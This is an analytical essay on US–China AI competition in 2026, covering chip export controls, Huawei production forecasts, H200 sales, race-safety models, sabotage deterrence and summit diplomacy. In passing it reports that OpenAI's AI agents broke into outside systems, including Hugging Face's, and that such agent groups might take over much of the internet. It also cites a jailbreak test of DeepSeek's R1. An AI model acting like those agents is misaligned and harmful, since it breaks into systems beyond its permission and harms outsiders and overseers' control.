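Advocates of selling can answer that a Chinese memory maker is more likely to build another factory if it knows that Nvidia won't take its market. This is plausible over five or ten years, although the Chinese government has been willing to pay for factories anyway.

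The argument about software doesn't depend on how many chips Huawei makes, because even a limited number of developers can find and fix many of the bugs in Huawei's CANN software. After the new restrictions of November 2026, The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reported that DeepSeek was training its next flagship models on Huawei chips. Alibaba's chief executive said the company was training its next models on its own chips. Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, called the restrictions "a huge boost" that had made everyone more determined to switch to Chinese hardware.

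### Forecasts for Huawei's output

McGuire and Epoch AI both forecast that Huawei will produce a very small fraction of Nvidia's computing power for the next few years:

| Forecast | Main assumption about Huawei | Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026, 4 million in 2027 | 5% in 2025, 4% in 2026, 2% in 2027 |
| McGuire, median case | Half as many chips | Under 3%, falling to 1% by 2027 |
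| Epoch AI, 2026 | 1.5 million chips, a third with foreign HBM | Under 4% |
| Epoch AI, to 2028 | Only Chinese-made HBM | About 1% |

McGuire considered the high case very aggressive, because 800,000 chips was twice the highest public estimate for 2025. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei did make about 800,000 that year. So people who relied on the public estimates underestimated Huawei, though much of its output used the foreign parts that are now running out.

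The percentages fall even as Huawei makes more chips, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster. McGuire calculated from the two companies' published plans that Nvidia's best chip was five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025 and would be 17 times as powerful by late 2027. McGuire also assumed that Nvidia would increase its production by half each year.

Epoch AI expects that by 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable HBM as China can make for Huawei, and will get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Nvidia's total output of computing power would therefore be about 99 times Huawei's (11 × 9). If Huawei also obtained smuggled HBM equal to ten times China's domestic supply, it would have 11 times as much memory as without smuggling, and its output could reach about 11% of Nvidia's.

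Both forecasts leave out other companies. McGuire estimates that the chipmaker Cambricon might add 12% to Huawei's total, while Google's chips would add 34% to Nvidia's, so including them would probably increase the American advantage.

At an engineering conference in 2026, Huawei presented a newer plan to double the performance of its chips in each of the next two generations, which would make the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, four times as powerful as the 950. A better manufacturing process would increase transistor density by only about 20%, so Huawei would have to get most of the improvement from larger dies or from more dies in each chip. Huawei also plans to stack layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding, but not in an AI chip until 2030, whereas Nvidia expects to sell chips with stacked logic in 2028.

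CXMT has started making HBM3, a generation of memory that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022. Only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times. That is a serious weakness now, but it also means supply could grow quickly without new machines. If CXMT raised the usable share to three-fifths, the same production lines would supply three times as much memory.

Hindustan Times also cites a forecast by the bank UBS that Chinese companies could supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. This is compatible with Epoch AI's forecast, because China could make almost all of its own AI chips and still have far fewer than it wants.

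### The H200 episode

In December 2025, Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 does about as many calculations per second as the H100, and far more than the H20 that Nvidia had sold there before. Critics had expected such sales to give China a great deal of computing power, while advocates had expected them to keep Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia.

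Under the January 2026 BIS rule, sales of a chip to China could not exceed half of its sales in the United States, and exports could not delay American orders. Chinese buyers had to screen remote users, and an independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment before it left the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips had to enter the United States first, and Nvidia's chips for China faced a 25% tariff on entry.

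Analysts disagreed about how many chips the rule allowed. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimated a limit of 890,000, and Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) put it at up to a million. In April, Phillips-Robins and Tan's *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) said the limit could be as high as two million and noted that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than that.

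Even the lowest of these limits would have let China add a lot of computing power. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, calculated that 890,000 H200s would increase China's computing power by more than 250% over its projected baseline for 2026. This probably overstates the effect, because it implies a baseline of only about 350,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI later estimated Huawei's 2026 output alone at 880,000. But on Epoch AI's figure, the H200s would still have added about as much computing power as Huawei.

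McGuire estimated that a much larger sale, of three million chips, would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could produce itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Progress calculated that the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China if there were no sales or smuggling, and 1.2 to 6.7 times as much if H200 sales were unrestricted.

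The US government approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Nvidia had earned nothing from these sales by April. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that there had been only "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Kessler was counting Hong Kong as well as the mainland.

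The Chinese government was the main obstacle. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites a July report in The Information that the government wanted companies to use Chinese processors for inference but was willing to let them buy limited numbers of H200s for training. The approvals might have covered fewer than 200,000 chips in total.

ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries of Nvidia H200 chips in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's American licence covered up to 100,000 chips but that most had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* adds that companies were to keep these chips in Hong Kong, which could not supply enough power to run them.

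By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Those chips would provide about two-thirds as much computing power as all the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Several large internet companies had each received only about 10,000.

Nvidia then stopped shipping the chips. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter ending October 25 but had no current plans to ship more, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. She gave no reason for the halt.

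These sales are hard to reconcile with a stockpile of 600,000 chips, which would have cost $12 billion even at $20,000 each. Some chips may have arrived after the quarter ended, or Nvidia may not yet have counted them as sold, but the sources may also have overestimated the stockpile.

### Chinese companies and the Chinese government

Chinese companies wanted the chips. Reuters' sources described small quantities arriving through intermediaries, and a server with eight H200s sold unofficially for more than six million yuan (about $900,000) at the end of October, three times its price a year earlier. But the Chinese government overruled the companies, although both sides of the debate had assumed that China would buy whatever the United States allowed it to.

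When Beijing earlier blocked imports of the weaker H20, McGuire thought this was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get a better chip. Beijing then got permission to buy a much better chip and blocked most imports of that too. The simpler explanation is that Beijing wants to protect Chinese chipmakers, though it might be holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

This also weakens the case for selling. If the Chinese government reserves much of the market for Huawei even when Nvidia is allowed to sell there, then Chinese policy, as well as American controls, gives Huawei captive customers. The United States also can't make Chinese companies dependent on chips that their government won't let them import.

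Huang's supporters could reply that the controls made Beijing suspicious. A government that has lost access to a supplier once has good reason not to rely on it again. The events of 2026 aren't enough to tell whether the controls were the cause, because they don't show what China would have done if the United States had never restricted sales. They suggest, however, that lifting restrictions now wouldn't restore the earlier relationship.

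The sales could still do harm even though China has refused the chips, because a licence lets Beijing decide when to take them. It could keep H200s out while Huawei needs customers and let them in when Chinese laboratories run short of chips. Hindustan Times suggests that chips from the Hong Kong stockpile could trickle into China to relieve the shortage caused by the November rule on rented compute.

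### Short and long timelines

Rhodium Group's December 2026 note gives numbers for the two policies. In its first scenario, Trump bargains with China and lets Chinese companies rent compute through the largest American cloud providers. In the second, the administration and Congress enforce controls on renting and smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. The table gives the American advantage in total compute, measured as the stock in the United States against everything available to Chinese companies:

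| | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining with China | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

If the choice of policy doesn't affect Chinese chipmaking, strict enforcement gives the United States the larger advantage in every column. But Huang and others argue that controls speed up Chinese chipmaking. If they are completely right, so that it grows fast under strict enforcement and slowly under bargaining, the American advantage in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy.

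Even in that case, strict enforcement would give the United States a larger advantage for several years before 2030, but afterwards it would face a stronger Chinese chip industry than if it had bargained. So the arrival date of decisive AI matters a great deal to people who think controls speed up Chinese chipmaking, and much less to people who think they don't.

If Anthropic is right that self-improving AI could soon make a lead decisive, a better Huawei chip in 2032 would come too late to matter. This is why Amodei was not very worried that China would eventually catch up in chipmaking. If AI instead changes economies and armies gradually over 15 years, China's ability to make its own chips could matter more than which country had more chips in 2027.

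The short-run benefit of denying China chips may be smaller than it looks from the ratios. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, raising the American advantage from seven times to 12 times adds about 2.4 months to the lead (ln(12/7) / ln 15 = 0.2 years). This assumes that training compute changes in proportion to total compute and that the controls don't also reduce distillation. Anyone who supports strict enforcement on these grounds has to think that a couple of months could be decisive, or that China's shortage of chips for running models also matters.

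American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* notes that Western export controls during the Cold War delayed the Soviet bloc's acquisition of technology but didn't prevent it. If AI takes 15 years to become decisive, controls on chips might likewise delay China without stopping it. Even so, a long timeline doesn't automatically favour lifting every control, because the United States could sell finished chips and still withhold the machines that make them. American, European and Japanese companies account for 89% of the value added in chipmaking equipment, so their governments could restrict it together, although their rules haven't always been equally strict.

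Because nobody knows when decisive AI will arrive, it also matters which mistakes governments can reverse. The United States can later sell a chip it has withheld, but it can't take back one it has sold. But Chinese developers who have moved from CUDA to Chinese software may never return. Zhang Yi, founder of the research firm iiMedia, predicted that the shift would become "irreversible" once Chinese hardware and software worked well together.

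### Options between selling and denial

Before 2022, the US government generally tried to stay one or two generations ahead of China in important technologies. The Biden administration instead sought as large a lead as possible. Phillips-Robins and Tan think the second Trump administration has returned to the older approach, since it reportedly planned to sell China chips about 18 months behind the best.

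A fixed delay on chip exports works badly when American and Chinese chips improve at different speeds. An 18-month delay could let Nvidia sell China its B300 by 2027, and that chip is almost seven times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950 in low-precision arithmetic. Phillips-Robins and Tan would instead allow only chips that match the best ones China can make in commercial quantities. This would exclude Nvidia's H200, which has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's 910C.

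Nvidia could then compete with Huawei without giving China the benefit of faster American progress. But Beijing turned away most H200s, which are better than anything Huawei sells, so it might be even less interested in a chip that is no better than Huawei's. Chinese companies may be more willing to buy one, since they ordered over three million of the weaker graphics cards that Nvidia can already sell in China.

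A limit on quantity would address the worry that China could build very large data centres from older chips. Phillips-Robins and Tan suggest allowing sales as long as the United States keeps eight or nine times as much compute as China. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, wants to stop sales whenever the ratio falls below ten to one.

Either rule would need an agreed measure of the ratio. Phillips-Robins and Tan put it between nine and 12 to one in April 2026, which would allow some sales. The estimates cited by Heffernan and Rhodium Group are closer to five or six to one, at which both rules would block every sale. Estimates of Huawei's production have also differed. The Trump administration expected Huawei to make 200,000 chips in 2025, while SemiAnalysis expected about 800,000.

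Renting is another compromise, because the owner keeps the chips. A column in Hindustan Times argues that American tolerance of rentals in Southeast Asia was a deliberate trade-off rather than a loophole. The policy drew Chinese AI companies away from Chinese chipmakers and, the column suggests, may have let the United States examine data passing through friendly countries. Miller writes in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem* that some analysts also considered it a possible source of leverage.

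This account has some support. According to Miller, Commerce Secretary Lutnick and other officials resisted tighter rules, so the government knew about the practice and allowed it to continue. But the column gives no evidence that anyone gathered useful intelligence. BIS's claim that its 2023 rule already prohibited such rentals is also hard to reconcile with a deliberate policy of permitting them. And any leverage was limited, because Chinese companies kept the models they had trained.

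Rhodium Group's bargaining scenario would preserve part of this arrangement by moving Chinese customers to American cloud companies, which the US government can supervise more easily. Rhodium thinks a muddled policy between its two scenarios is more likely, because the administration fears Chinese retaliation and different advisers gain and lose influence. Rhodium expects Beijing to keep pursuing self-sufficiency in that case too.

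## Whether a large lead makes the contest safer

Anthropic wants a large American lead partly because it thinks a close contest would be dangerous. It argues that if Chinese models are only a few months behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months would give American developers time for safety work and the United States more influence over AI safety in China.

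Anthropic points out that by 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results. When CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a common technique for bypassing safeguards, the model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures suggest that Chinese developers take fewer precautions, but they don't show that close competition is the reason. American developers compete fiercely with one another and still do more testing. A longer American lead also wouldn't make a carelessly built Chinese model safe.

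How much a lead helps depends on how much time safety work needs. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete measures safety campaigners have asked for would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%, which is small enough for almost any US lead to cover. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two of work on alignment (getting AI systems to behave as people intend) could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress.

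A lead of 12 to 24 months would therefore make the most difference if Amodei is right. If Lifland is right, even 24 months is too short. If a few undemanding rules are enough, the present lead of about six months is long enough.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of the pressure to cut safety work. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

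Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team, *Δ*. Suppose the leader chooses safety level *s*. The second team can win only by choosing a level just below *s* − *Δ*, so its expected payoff from winning is about *s* − *Δ*. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). The second team therefore has no reason to compete as long as

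*s* − *Δ* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* ≤ *Δ*/*e*

The leader chooses the highest safety level that satisfies this condition, which is *Δ*/*e*, or complete safety if *Δ* is larger than *e*. If *e* is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the leader's safety level is 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. Doubling the lead to 0.6 reduces that chance to 40%.

This supports Anthropic's claim, but halving enmity (*e*) would reduce the danger by exactly as much as doubling the lead. Enmity probably depends on what the loser expects. A government that expects the winner to dominate it has more reason to take risks than one that expects to share the benefits. If a policy doubled both the American lead and enmity, the leader would be no safer.

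Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know only their own capability and teams that know nobody's, including their own. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 1:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
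| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

The race is safest when nobody knows who is ahead, because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close has more reason to cut safety. A higher *μ* always reduces the risk, because differences in capability then matter more than willingness to take risks. More teams make the race more dangerous, except that they can make it safer when teams know only their own capability and *μ* is high.

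The model leaves out several things that matter here. It assumes that only the first AI counts, so a team gains nothing by winning early or by a wide margin, whereas real companies earn more if they are further ahead. The model also treats all rivals alike. If an American company is two months ahead of another American company and six months ahead of the best Chinese one, its safety level depends on the two-month lead, so slowing China down wouldn't change it.

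### What developers did with their lead in 2026

Some critics think a leader will use its lead to go faster. The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's attempt to lead the industry encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence too. Amodei partly agrees. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a leading company has more influence over other companies' safety practices, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

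American companies used some of their lead for safety in 2026. OpenAI paused work and cancelled a release after its AI agents broke into outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. In November, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from that month to January to improve security and alignment. It also stopped using each newly trained frontier model in its first 14 days for research on future models, except for safety research. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to alignment and security.

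OpenAI's pauses are weak evidence that a lead makes developers more careful, because its agents had just attacked outsiders and it might have paused whatever the size of its lead. Anthropic's delay is better evidence, since Amodei said no security incident had prompted it. But the delay was small compared with the American lead. Anthropic kept doing other research during the six weeks, and in Lifland's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. Keeping the 14-day wait as AI research accelerates would help more, because Lifland estimates that it would delay fully automated AI research by about two weeks.

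Amodei nevertheless called the six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. Competition at home may therefore constrain a company more than competition with China does. A law covering every American developer would address this more directly than a longer lead over China would. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland thinks would delay fully automated AI research by about two months.

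Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Trump argued against slowing down because the United States was ahead of China and had to stay there, since "whoever wins AI wins". Leavy (2026) sided with him in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Amodei would use part of the lead for safety, whereas Trump wants to protect all of it, however long it is. If the US government takes Trump's view, a 24-month lead might make the contest no safer than a six-month lead would.

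### Whether slowing down would cost the lead

A slowdown may set the United States back less than opponents of a slowdown fear. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts the American advantage in compute at about nine to one and considers it more valuable than a few months' lead in research. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research about 1.9 times as fast. The American laboratory could then match the Chinese laboratory's pace with about 29% of its own compute and use much of the rest for safety, security or customers.

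Parrack also thinks a steadier pace might cause no overall delay if it prevented failed training runs and forced pauses. By then, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' behaviour, and he estimates that its setbacks had delayed it by weeks or months.

ChinaTalk reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. If Chinese developers gain about six months from following American ones, and American companies hold each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the real gap might stay the same or even grow. A limit on American companies' research compute would shrink the lead, but ChinaTalk doubts that it would eliminate it.

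Both arguments have limits. American companies would have to protect their model weights, since theft could erase the lead overnight, and China could pool its chips in one laboratory. Chinese developers would also gain less from following American ones as the gap narrowed, so a slowdown lasting years would eventually leave them to make their own progress. Still, if Parrack and ChinaTalk are even roughly right, the United States could slow down somewhat without first extending its lead to 12 or 24 months, as long as it kept its advantage in chips.

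### Deterrence by sabotage

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that is behind can only take more risks or accept defeat. A government that is behind could also try to stop the leader, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that one probably would. The paper was written by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who was then running the data company Scale AI.

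Hendrycks and colleagues reason that one state's bid for superintelligence threatens every other state, because it might lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate the rest. Its rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project, and a state that expects sabotage has less reason to start one. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and they think it already exists.

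MAIM poses a problem for anyone who wants a unipolar AI world. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence because they don't expect China to wait until the United States can dictate terms. Anthropic doesn't propose such a project, but a 24-month lead that kept growing might alarm Chinese leaders just as much.

A rival would go further to stop the leader if it expected the lead to be more decisive. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 10% chance that American AI will let the United States dominate China, and think sabotage would halve that chance. They would be risking war with a nuclear power to reduce the danger by five percentage points. If they put the chance at 80%, the same sabotage would reduce it by 40 points. So the more convincingly American officials say that AI will bring dominance, the more reason China has to sabotage it.

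Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It held back, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. A powerful state may therefore decide against preventive action even when its rival is much weaker.

Hendrycks and colleagues say MAIM could be stable, but only if governments maintain certain conditions. They say each side should make clear how it would respond to various steps by the other, so that a minor incident doesn't start a war by mistake. Governments should also put AI data centres far from cities, to limit deaths in an attack, and let rivals see enough of what happens in them to know whether a project is dangerous.

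The last condition may be the hardest to meet. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show whether its chips are serving customers or training a more dangerous model. Even METR, working inside Anthropic, could only roughly estimate how much the company's progress had accelerated. A foreign intelligence service would usually know less, so it might miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one.

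American companies also have a strong reason to keep rivals out, because a spy who can monitor a project might steal its methods or weights. Better security would protect the American lead but could leave China unsure how large it is. Inspectors could report a few agreed facts without revealing how a model works, but the two governments would first have to negotiate the terms.

It is also unclear what should count as a bid for dominance. Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a broad spectrum, so it may not provide a clear limit. China might object once AI leads a quarter of an American company's research, as Claude does by Anthropic's own measure, or only once it leads nearly all of it, or never. If neither government knows the other's limit, American developers could pass China's without realising.

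Sabotage could also escalate. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that better surveillance and security might eventually make covert sabotage impossible. Deterrence would then depend on threats of open military attack, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) accepts that mutual threats of sabotage may become the default but expresses considerable uncertainty about how stable they would be.

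MAIM gives good reason to expect that an excluded rival won't simply accept its position, but much less reason to expect that threats will produce a safe balance, especially if each government has to guess what the other is building.

### The risk to Taiwan

A contest over AI could also make a war over Taiwan more likely. If Chinese leaders thought American AI would soon make the island impossible to take, they might act sooner. Export controls also reduce what China would lose from such a war, because it already can't buy the best chips that TSMC makes there.

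But a war would be a poor way to catch up in AI. The United States has about five times as much compute as China. On the Institute for Progress's figures, Chinese chipmakers are adding about a million H100-equivalents a year to a national total of 4.6 million. If a war stopped all new chip supplies to the United States, while Chinese factories kept working and everyone kept their existing chips, the American advantage would still be about four to one after a year. China would also probably lose access to rented chips and to the foreign parts its own chipmakers need.

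China's claim to Taiwan is also much older than the contest over AI, so chips would be at most one motive among several. But fear of a permanent American advantage in AI could still influence China's leaders, even if they expected a war to leave China with fewer chips.

Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make more advanced chips at home so that it depends less on Taiwan. This would protect the American supply, but it might also make some Taiwanese people wonder whether the United States would still defend them. New factories take years to build, so Taiwan would remain important throughout the period when Amodei expects the contest to be decided.

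### Whether there is a race at all

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, thinks talk of an AI race is itself dangerous. In a 2018 paper, he and Stephen Cave distinguished three dangers. Race rhetoric can make cooperation harder even if nobody is racing. An actual race can lead developers to neglect safety. And one side might win, which could concentrate power or provoke conflict. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argued that there was little evidence that China was racing the United States to superintelligence, and that American claims to the contrary could help start such a race.

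Some people who promoted the idea of a race also had money at stake. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that Palantir won government contracts worth up to $10 billion, and that Scale AI received a $249 million deal from the Defense Department in 2022. It also says Biden's chip restrictions came partly from a belief that the first country to build human-level AI would gain irreversible dominance. These financial interests are a reason to examine the evidence about China's aims separately, though they don't make that belief false.

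Kyle Chan thinks the Chinese government has focused more on adopting AI widely and using compute efficiently than on building superintelligence first. Its AI+ plan, published in August 2025, sets targets for how widely people and companies should use AI by 2027 and 2030. Anthropic agrees that the plan gives high priority to using AI throughout the economy and government.

Beijing left about 600,000 of Nvidia's advanced H200 chips waiting in Hong Kong to protect its own chipmakers, which fits Chan's view. It probably would not have done so if it believed that a lead of a few months would decide which country dominates this century.

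Chinese companies' behaviour fits Chan's view less well. Zhipu wants a model that trains itself, and ByteDance and Alibaba tried to buy more than a million H200s for data centres abroad. The Chinese government could also change its priorities quickly if it came to believe American claims about superintelligence. Chan's view is therefore good evidence about Chinese policy so far, but weaker evidence about what China would do if AI started to improve much faster.

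In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks which capabilities a country has to lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model is supposed to produce military domination. He also asks why anyone should assume that people would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances. If they wouldn't, the winner would gain very little from the race.

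If Ó hÉigeartaigh and Chan are right, the choice between a bipolar and a unipolar AI world is misleading, because it assumes that both countries want the same thing and will pursue it whatever the consequences. American officials would then be overestimating *e*, the enmity between competitors in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and could increase it by acting on that estimate.

### Agreement as a third outcome

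In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face attack had shown that groups of AI agents could behave in ways nobody had asked for. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

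Amodei supported restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, along with stronger measures against theft and distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He did not propose relaxing chip controls in return for Chinese cooperation. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called his proposal an attempt to hold China back and exclude it from global AI governance.

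An agreement is possible even with chip controls in place. The United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the years when the two superpowers negotiated limits on nuclear weapons. But China may see little benefit in a deal that slows both countries while preserving an American advantage. A limit on each country's AI research compute might interest China more than a general promise to be careful, because it would restrict the side with more chips.

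Anthropic thinks talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. A country that is far behind might accept stricter terms because it can't win the race, or it might refuse because it expects the terms to make its weakness permanent. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy while only the United States had the bomb. The two countries agreed on their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, when their forces were much more equal. That history doesn't support Anthropic's view, although it is only one case.

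Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, American companies would resume at the slowest pace that kept them ahead. But the American lead in AI is about six months, and the talks that led to the 1972 missile agreement took two and a half years. To keep its lead, the United States would have to end its pause before the talks finished, unless China also paused during them.

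Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Hendrycks and colleagues also doubt that countries would respect an unverified moratorium, because each would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Outside evaluators could help if both countries admitted them, but Amodei's first step covers only companies that agree to let them in.

To deal with the worst risks, an agreement would also have to include countries that are not American allies. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* points out that a biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people whatever their government's alliances. A loss of control in a Chinese laboratory could also harm Americans, even if American laboratories were safe.

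### What Trump and Xi have agreed

When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, he and Trump agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI safety. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, according to the White House, they also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Amodei welcomed the channel, which he described as a hotline for reporting incidents. A hotline could prevent one country from mistaking the other's runaway AI for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

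Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The two leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" in the countries' overall relationship. The Chinese foreign ministry gave no details or timetable for the plan, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

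BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders also agreed on minimum guardrails for AI, which Xinhua's account doesn't mention. BigGo Finance adds that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it specifically. Without a definition, a list of rules or a way to check compliance, the reported guardrails would be only a statement of intent.

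The American rule on rented chips took effect on the day of the meeting. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed it, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). He Weiwen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told the newspaper that the two countries had to manage such differences to keep relations from worsening. China was asking for cooperation on AI safety while objecting to the controls that Amodei considers essential.

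Several analysts thought China had gained more from the year's summits. Kuo Yu-jen, of National Sun Yat-sen University in Taiwan, said Xi's aim was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". Delay would also make sense for a country that expected its own chip industry to catch up eventually. But talks that help China delay can also prepare for later negotiations, because the two governments would need regular contact before they could negotiate anything more demanding.

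Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told the newspaper that progress was easier on farm trade than on AI and chip controls.
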